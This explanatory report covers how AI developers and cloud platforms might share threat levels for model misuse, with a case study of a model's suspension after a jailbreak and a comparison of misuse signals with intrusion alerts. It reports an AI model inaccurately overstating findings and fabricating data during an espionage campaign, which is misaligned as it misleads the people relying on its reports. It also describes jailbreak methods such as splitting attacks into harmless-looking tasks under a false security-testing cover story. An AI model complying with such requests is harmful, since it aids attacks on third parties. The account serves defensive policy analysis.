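# Coordinating threat levels between AI developers and the platforms that deploy their models

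## Developers, platforms and the scales they use

Companies that train large AI models usually sell them through several outlets. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through the AI services of three cloud companies: Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Foundry from Microsoft, and Agent Platform from Google Cloud. More than one cloud company also sells OpenAI's GPT models. The company that trains a model and sets the conditions for its use is the *developer*. A company that offers the model to its own customers is a *platform*, and each route by which customers reach the model is a *channel*.

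When a developer sells a model through many channels, the evidence of misuse is scattered among them. Someone who wants the model's help with a cyberattack can hold accounts with two clouds and the developer, so that no single company can see all of the work or cut off all of their access. One answer is a shared *threat level*, a state declared to all the parties that defines how dangerous the present situation is and what each of them must do about it. For this to work, the companies have to agree on what each level means, what evidence raises it, who checks that evidence, who is told of the change and how the level comes down again. They also need to know which of them can do any of this, which varies between channels more than one would expect from the product names.

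### Jailbreaks, classifiers and retention

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, lists some common forms, in which the attacker rewords the request, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context to get a model to comply with something it would refuse if asked plainly. Other jailbreaks rely on repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

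Since training can fail, companies also screen prompts and outputs with a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks the harmful ones. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defines a classifier as a system that assigns content a type of harm and a level of confidence.

A classifier that looks at one request at a time will miss work that an attacker has spread over many. *Data retention* means keeping prompts and outputs for a period so that they can be analysed together. Many business customers want *zero data retention*, under which nobody stores prompts and outputs once the model has answered. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) that it can detect sophisticated misuse only by correlating stored data across time and accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to spot without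 doing so. Anthropic had reason to press this point, because it was defending a policy that many regulated customers had found hard to live with. The point is still hard to dispute, because investigators cannot compare new requests with earlier ones that were not stored.

### Who does what on each channel

AWS runs the models on Bedrock. After a developer hands over a model, AWS copies it and the software needed to run it into a "Model Deployment Account". There is one account for each developer in each AWS Region, and the Bedrock team owns and operates them all. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers cannot access these accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or Bedrock customers' prompts and outputs.

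Anthropic retains some control over this channel through the conditions it sets. Its Fable models share an underlying model with the restricted Mythos line but have extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic supplies them only where human reviewers can examine the traffic, and AWS does that reviewing itself. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of late November 2026, AWS keeps Fable prompts and outputs in its own systems for up to 30 days and does not pass them to Anthropic. Customers who have not permitted AWS to review them cannot use the model. The October 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review of Fable traffic to what a classifier has flagged. For OpenAI's models, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic and analyses it automatically.

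Anthropic also writes a usage policy that Bedrock customers must follow in addition to AWS's own terms. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the developer's policy before building, because some restrictions are absolute and others apply unless the developer grants an exception. AWS sees breaches, knows the customer and enforces the policy. It emails the address on the account to ask for an explanation, and may suspend the customer from one model or from all of Bedrock. It is unclear how much Anthropic learns about these breaches. In June 2026 AWS said that it might share statistics from its classifiers with developers, but never the content. The October text no longer mentions this.

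Microsoft and Anthropic divide the work almost the other way round for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft once told customers that its AI platform ran entirely on its own servers, with no live connection to the developers. It still acts as the data processor, the company that handles customers' data on their behalf, for models that it hosts itself, but Claude is an exception. In *Clarification Need*, an April 2026 question on Microsoft's support forum, Meyer (2026) cited documentation under which Anthropic ran Claude on infrastructure that it managed, while Microsoft handled identity, billing and the interface that customers' programs call. A Microsoft moderator confirmed this division.

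That description is now out of date for some models but still correct for the most closely guarded ones. By July 2026, Foundry customers could choose between two hosting options. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of 26 November 2026, some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure, but Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's. The list may change, since Anthropic stated in its launch announcement, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, that it wants the two options to match over time. Anthropic operates the service under both options, and Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor even for the Azure version.

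Accounts differ slightly on where flagged content goes. InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, reported in July that content flagged for Anthropic's safety team could leave Azure even under the Azure-hosted option. By November, Anthropic said that flagged content was stored on Azure and that its own systems held only classifier scores, identifiers, billing records and similar data. The arrangement may have changed in between. In both accounts, Anthropic reviews the flagged content.

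Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms, one managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic. In the Google-managed form, Google operates the service, sets rate limits, bills customers, governs the data and sets model retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's own, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days on models it designates "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google and the developers both run automated tools over the logged data, and Google's staff may review what the tools flag.

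Google Cloud and Anthropic describe the sharing of that data differently. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Anthropic tells them that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools read the logs there, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether they do. Any joint procedure would have to settle this, because it determines whether Anthropic can investigate a report about a Google customer itself or has to ask Google to do so.

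The table shows the position for a Fable model in late November 2026. The entry on suspension in Foundry is an inference from which company operates each part of the service: Anthropic could refuse to serve the requests, and Microsoft could withdraw the credentials.

| | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Cloud (Google managed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic | Google |
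| Holds identity and billing | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
| Keeps prompts and outputs | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic | Google; Anthropic's access unclear |
| Reviews flagged content | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic | Google; Anthropic's part unclear |
| Writes the usage policy | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic and Google |
| Can suspend a customer | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic or Microsoft | Google |
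| Main source | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic | Google Cloud |

Who handles retained data depends on the offering as well as the cloud. AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data much as it does for direct customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned scheme whose design Anthropic announced in September 2026, a bank or hospital could store the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems would analyse it, and the flags would go to the customer's own staff. An agreement on threat levels therefore has to specify the offering, and sometimes the type of customer, before it can assign duties.

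### Three scales with overlapping words

A *capability threshold* is a developer's judgement of what a model could do, and it determines which safeguards the model needs before release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve companies' safety policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR quotes OpenAI's two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" when its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have robust safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" when it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development.

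Anthropic applies the same idea to the models it sells through cloud platforms. *Covered Models* lists the Anthropic models whose capabilities call for extra safeguards, which apply on every platform that offers those models. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to the list on 9 November 2026, so the 30-day retention rule applies to it wherever it is sold.

A *severity rating* scores a single finding or incident. For example, the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others and published in July 2026, assigns each reported jailbreak a band from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

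A threat level describes the whole situation at a given time and comes with duties. There is no published example to draw on, so the following one is invented. On a four-step scale from 0 (routine) to 3 (withdrawal of the model), declaring level 2 would require the developer and every platform to restrict the model on all channels.

The terms are easy to misread. METR also quotes Microsoft's framework, which rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical risk. The same words could describe an incident or an alert, so an engineer who receives a message that a model is "at high" cannot tell whether it refers to a past capability evaluation or an attack in progress.

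The two meanings can diverge because they rest on different evidence. Tests of the model show whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and its capabilities stay the same even when few people are trying to misuse them. The threat level depends on whether anyone is trying to exploit those capabilities and whether the safeguards are holding. If the classifiers around Fable 5.2 are working, the retained logs contain only the usual failed attempts, and nobody has reported a successful jailbreak, then the threat level is routine even though Fable 5.2 is still a Covered Model.

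A model like this should be in that state most of the time. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer whose model crosses a threshold must apply safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time the model is on sale, the developer has already responded to the threshold by adding the classifiers and the retention rule. If companies also raised the threat level because the model had crossed the threshold, the level would never come down, and their staff would soon stop paying attention to it.

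Conversely, a weaker model, below every threshold, might warrant a raised threat level if a criminal group were using it to run a large fraud campaign on several clouds. A severity rating doesn't determine the threat level either. If a researcher privately reports a jailbreak in the top severity band and the developer closes it the same afternoon, the threat level may not need to change. Several low-rated findings could justify raising it if investigators trace them to one persistent attacker.

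### What exists in November 2026

Parts of a joint scheme are already in place. Anthropic's retention conditions bind customers on every cloud that sells its Covered Models. Google's "Advanced AI" rules put the leading models of two competing developers under one monitoring system. On Bedrock, AWS coordinates with the developer when deciding whether to exempt a customer from retention. The industry also has the draft severity scale, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum have an information-sharing agreement.

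As of 26 November 2026, no developer and platform appear to have published a standing set of threat levels that binds them both. Private contracts might contain one, and the moderator who answered Meyer noted that the commercial agreements between Microsoft and Anthropic may include unpublished terms. But an unpublished arrangement between two companies would not help a third company that sells the same model.

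Most of the published measures also don't change with the threat level. AWS, for example, keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days regardless of the threat. One measure that can change is Anthropic's data retention requirement. Anthropic lets some eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for a limited time, but it reserves the right to withdraw that permission in response to misuse. Anthropic alone makes that decision, and it has not stated a specific trigger.

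## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that Amazon was selling through Bedrock. About a day after Amazon reported the finding to US officials, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from every channel, and customers had no access to it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was, and they and the platforms had not agreed beforehand on how to assess it.

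### The release and Amazon's finding

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, its less guarded counterpart. Only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. In April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had judged a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It tried to sell Fable 5, a model of that strength, to everyone while blocking the dangerous uses. AWS told customers that the older Opus 4.8 would answer in Fable's place when a prompt about cybersecurity or biology looked harmful.

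AWS sold Fable 5 from the first day, but some Bedrock customers immediately disputed the data-retention terms, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, announced that the model was also available on Google Cloud on 9 June.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that making any model immune to jailbreaks was probably impossible. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that, according to the model card, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days. The news that someone had found a jailbreak was therefore not surprising in itself, and its importance depended on how much the jailbreak let an attacker do.

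Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in the week of its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Herrera and Nolan reported in Fortune that Amazon promptly told Anthropic (*The week that changed AI*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that it happened almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else on Thursday 11 June. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models worried him too. A source quoted by Politico said that the government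 had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, considered it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request.

Officials may also have received more than one warning. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS wrote that researchers at several of these companies had also jailbroken the model. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies had independent findings, officials had better grounds to act than Amazon's report alone provided.

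Amazon found the problem, but it also distributed the model, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of Anthropic's computing power. Its report is hard to read as an attack on a competitor, since Amazon stood to lose money if the model went offline. But Amazon also sells cloud services to governments, so it has reason to be seen raising security risks early. It would say only that governments often seek its counsel on such risks and that it doesn't share the details. There was no agreed route for a report of this kind, and Amazon went to both the developer and a cabinet secretary.

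### From the first calls to the order

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called a meeting of top White House officials in response to the warnings, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time that day, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. Herrera and Nolan's source at Anthropic also said that the company received no warning before the ultimatum.

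David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI and crypto czar, publicly gave the government's version the next day. According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that Amodei declined and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness".

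The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That was almost three hours after the ninety minutes from the 1 p.m. call had ended. The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within a country of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US rules also count giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

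Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Lutnick could name the feared users without identifying the flaw they would exploit.

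It remains unclear whether a Chinese group was already involved. Semafor attributed that claim to unnamed sources, and later summaries of its report don't match. Nolan describes a suspicion that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak Amazon found, while Tom's Hardware describes a suspicion that such a group had accessed Mythos. Those would be different incidents calling for different responses. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

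### Shutting down every channel

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when the suspension took effect. He could still use Fable through Anthropic's app and its coding tool at 9:01 p.m. Eastern Time. He then ran a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's programming interface. The last request succeeded at 9:57 p.m., and the first failed at 9:59 p.m. with an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. His access ended about 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. He tested only one account on one channel, but the result fits reports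 by Axios and Fortune that Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

Bedrock needed a separate step because AWS runs the models there. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) includes a copy of the AWS status notice, timestamped 9:26 p.m. Eastern Time, about half an hour before Willison lost access. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to immediately revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the directive. The notice appeared within about four hours of the order, but it doesn't show when the last Bedrock request went through.

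The chain of suppliers extends beyond the three large clouds. Vercel, for example, resells access to many companies' models through its AI Gateway, which had also offered Fable. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider was still routing their traffic to the suspended models through managed services or secondary platforms. It also suggested that they look for software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company could have been using Fable 5 through such software without choosing it.

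### How serious the finding was

On 12 June, Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. It said that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, which unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and that none had found one for Fable 5. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, because applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

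Sacks rejected this, arguing that it was hard to call a bypass anything but serious when it let people operate a cyberweapon. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models on the market as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

I think of this as mostly a disagreement about what one is measuring.

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while officials judged it by the abilities the safeguard was meant to restrict. The same gap in a weaker model would worry officials less, even if the model gave the same answers, because bypassing the safeguard would give access to weaker abilities.

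Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and with partners including Amazon, and ran tests that mainly address the first measure. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June, as its statement of 12 June had mentioned only the finding of vulnerabilities.

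If these results are right, the material in Amazon's report gave an attacker very little that was new. But they come from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from that conclusion, and its announcement gave no number of attempts or success rates. The results are also weaker evidence of what the same technique could have got from Fable 5 on a harder target. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models. It said its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreaks reported so far had got into this margin or slightly beyond it without reaching the core harmful behaviour.

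One outside expert, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report and that defenders need this kind of help from AI models. Her opinion was informed, because Anthropic had given her the report, but the two sides had not jointly chosen her as a reviewer.

Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The remedy therefore makes much more sense if the concern was what else Fable 5 might do than if it was the vulnerabilities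 themselves.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, gave Vercel's customers the same warning and suggested setting up another model to take over when a classifier stopped a request.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary gives no figures and covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't confirm the 99% figure or settle whether Amazon's finding was dangerous. Still, CAISI's reported praise for the original safeguards fits poorly with the order, which another part of the same department had issued because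 of a gap in them.

### The return

Herrera and Nolan reported that senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but that the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement that would restore access and include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The evaluation came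 from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Claude, reports in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it got an answer from the model at 2:50 a.m. Eastern Time that day. Its requests succeeded through Bedrock's US routing option but failed through the global one, and a second Bedrock interface returned a message that the model did not exist. A platform can evidently list a model as active while some customers still can't reach it.

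### Decisions without an agreed procedure

The first gap was in judging severity. Anthropic wrote afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and governments had none for when to act. That complaint led to the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. CNAS wanted the government to have its own standing process, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate the risk.

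Nobody had settled what counted as proof either. On 12 June Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order, but it could not be sure. Anthropic and the officials demanding that it fix the flaw may therefore have spent the day arguing from different evidence. An agreement requiring whoever found the flaw to send both of them the same report would have been an easy way to prevent this.

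Anthropic obeyed the order, but the government's legal authority to issue it is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. A recent executive order had called for security reviews of new models, but Anthropic released Fable 5 before that process was in place. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and that officials had not objected.

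The jailbreak alone makes it hard to explain why the order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted users, so a way past Fable's safeguards made little difference to it. Earlier friction may explain the order's wider scope. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, among them a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The order also applied to people from allied countries. In Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California objected that it barred even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from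 research and development. Officials had asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and the public accounts mention no intermediate step, such as closer monitoring or tighter limits on cybersecurity requests while Anthropic trained the classifier.

The conditions for lifting the suspension emerged only during the talks. Officials reportedly insisted at first on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. They eventually accepted a classifier that stopped one technique almost every time, along with promises from Anthropic. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

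## How AI misuse signals differ from conventional security threats

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned a flaw that researchers had found by testing. Threat levels also have to account for people who are trying to do harm, and companies will mostly learn about them through *misuse signals*, meaning evidence from prompts, outputs, accounts or outside reports that someone may be using a model to do damage. Security teams have long graded *intrusion alerts*, which warn that someone may have entered a network or an account without permission. Some of their practice carries over, but a misuse signal is usually harder to interpret than an intrusion alert, and this limits what a threat level can safely be based on.

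### Customers with valid credentials

An intrusion alert indicates that someone may have entered a network without permission, which is a problem whatever they do there. Someone who misuses an AI model often has permission to use it. They have opened an account, accepted the terms, paid the bill and sent requests through the same interface as everyone else, so the company has to judge what they are asking for.

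A request often doesn't show whether it is misuse. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, may need the same exploit code as a criminal. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers around four groups of requests: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. For the high-risk group, it considers whether work is legitimate or harmful to depend on who is doing it and with whose authorisation. Users can state both in a prompt, but they can't prove them there. Anthropic therefore intends to block the whole high-risk group on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to trusted users.

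Checking a user's credentials is of limited help in detecting misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims through HackerOne, a service that pays people for reporting security flaws. If that was true, a background check would have identified him as a genuine bug hunter. Intent can remain unclear even after a full investigation. The same report describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic banned the users but did not assert that they intended harm, because they were working scientists.

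### Work divided into harmless pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

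The operators built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The program broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the program kept track of the whole attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests.

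Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At peak activity, the group sent several requests per second. The sustained activity revealed the campaign. Anthropic then took ten days to map its full extent, banning accounts as it found them.

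Intrusion analysts also have to piece events together, but usually within a network whose records they control. If GTG-1002 had divided the same tasks among three cloud providers, each would have held requests that looked ordinary. Keeping the traffic for 30 days would have helped only if someone could compare the three providers' records.

Attackers outside cybersecurity have also split harmful projects into requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic found that a group developing guided weapons had split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to look up suppliers, request prices and draft tender documents. Each request seemed mundane, but together they formed a scheme to evade export controls.

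Many outside researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get more cooperation from these models than anyone else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new. Ars Technica pointed out that the attackers had relied on open-source tools that defenders already knew how to detect, and asked whether more human involvement would have produced more successful break-ins.

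Some critics went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The technology news site The Stack quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would stamp out open-source models. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, has since added the campaign to the catalogue and attributes it to a "likely China nexus" actor. But the entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it isn't independent confirmation.

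Most of the doubts concern how autonomous and effective the campaign was. They do less to weaken the claim that matters for threat levels, which is that an attacker can divide an operation into requests that look harmless. A failed attack can show this as well as a successful one. However, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account, because the evidence is in its logs.

The Stack also reported complaints that Anthropic had given defenders too little usable information. The 2025 report lists none of the attackers' internet addresses or domains. Anthropic said it had notified industry partners, but a platform with only the published report could not have searched its own records for the same group. By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing such details for several of the groups it had banned.

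### Victims that neither company can observe

A company that receives an intrusion alert is usually the potential victim. It can examine the affected machine, interview the employee whose password was used, and find out what is missing. When someone uses a model to attack a third party, the developer and the platform can see the preparations but not the victim's network.

Records of AI misuse may also be wrong about what happened. Anthropic reported that during the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. A model's logged report of a successful break-in is therefore evidence of an attempt, and someone has to ask the target whether it succeeded.

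Companies sometimes learn the outcome of misuse by luck. The weapons developers test-fired a guided rocket, and Anthropic inferred that the test had failed because they came back within hours to ask Claude why. More often the information has to come from outside the company. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian influence operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

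A misuse signal can arrive before there is any victim. A social media company generally discovers an influence operation once the posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic can catch the operators while they are still planning the campaign and writing the material. It can also catch malware that someone has developed but not yet used. A threat scale that required confirmed damage, as many incident scales do, would lose this advantage.

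### Bypasses without a patch

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor can usually fix it for every customer who installs the update. Jailbreaks can rarely be fixed so completely. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report addressed only one technique, and Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to have no near-term remedy because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model. GTG-1002's cover story suggests why, since a model that is useful to honest security testers has to accept some users' claims to be security testers.

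Even a successful fix may only send the attacker to another model. Anthropic reported that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills to train their own model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, they switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. In a biological case, a reseller took prompts that Claude had refused and sent them to more permissive models. In both cases, the developer that improved its safeguards would see the misuse stop, although the people behind it had moved to other models.

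How much a bypass matters also depends on what attackers can do without it, and that baseline changes as other tools improve. Amazon's capability threshold accounts for this by counting only "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Intrusion alerts don't have this complication, because a break-in is still a break-in even if the tools used are widely available.

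### What 832 banned accounts show

If single requests are ambiguous, a user's overall behaviour might still help identify them as dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested several of the usual indicators on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted techniques from a summary of each account's activity and matched them to ATT&CK, which groups techniques into 14 tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics.

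Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. The researchers rejected multiplication because it would hide cases they wanted to catch, such as a user who has built working malware but has no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

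Familiar warning signs were weak predictors of this risk score. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the score had a correlation of 0.27 with the number of techniques an account used and 0.28 with the actor's technical skill. Whether someone used the chat interface, the coding tool or the programming interface made no measurable difference. Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, though several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it used a program to chain its techniques together, which ATT&CK had no entry for.

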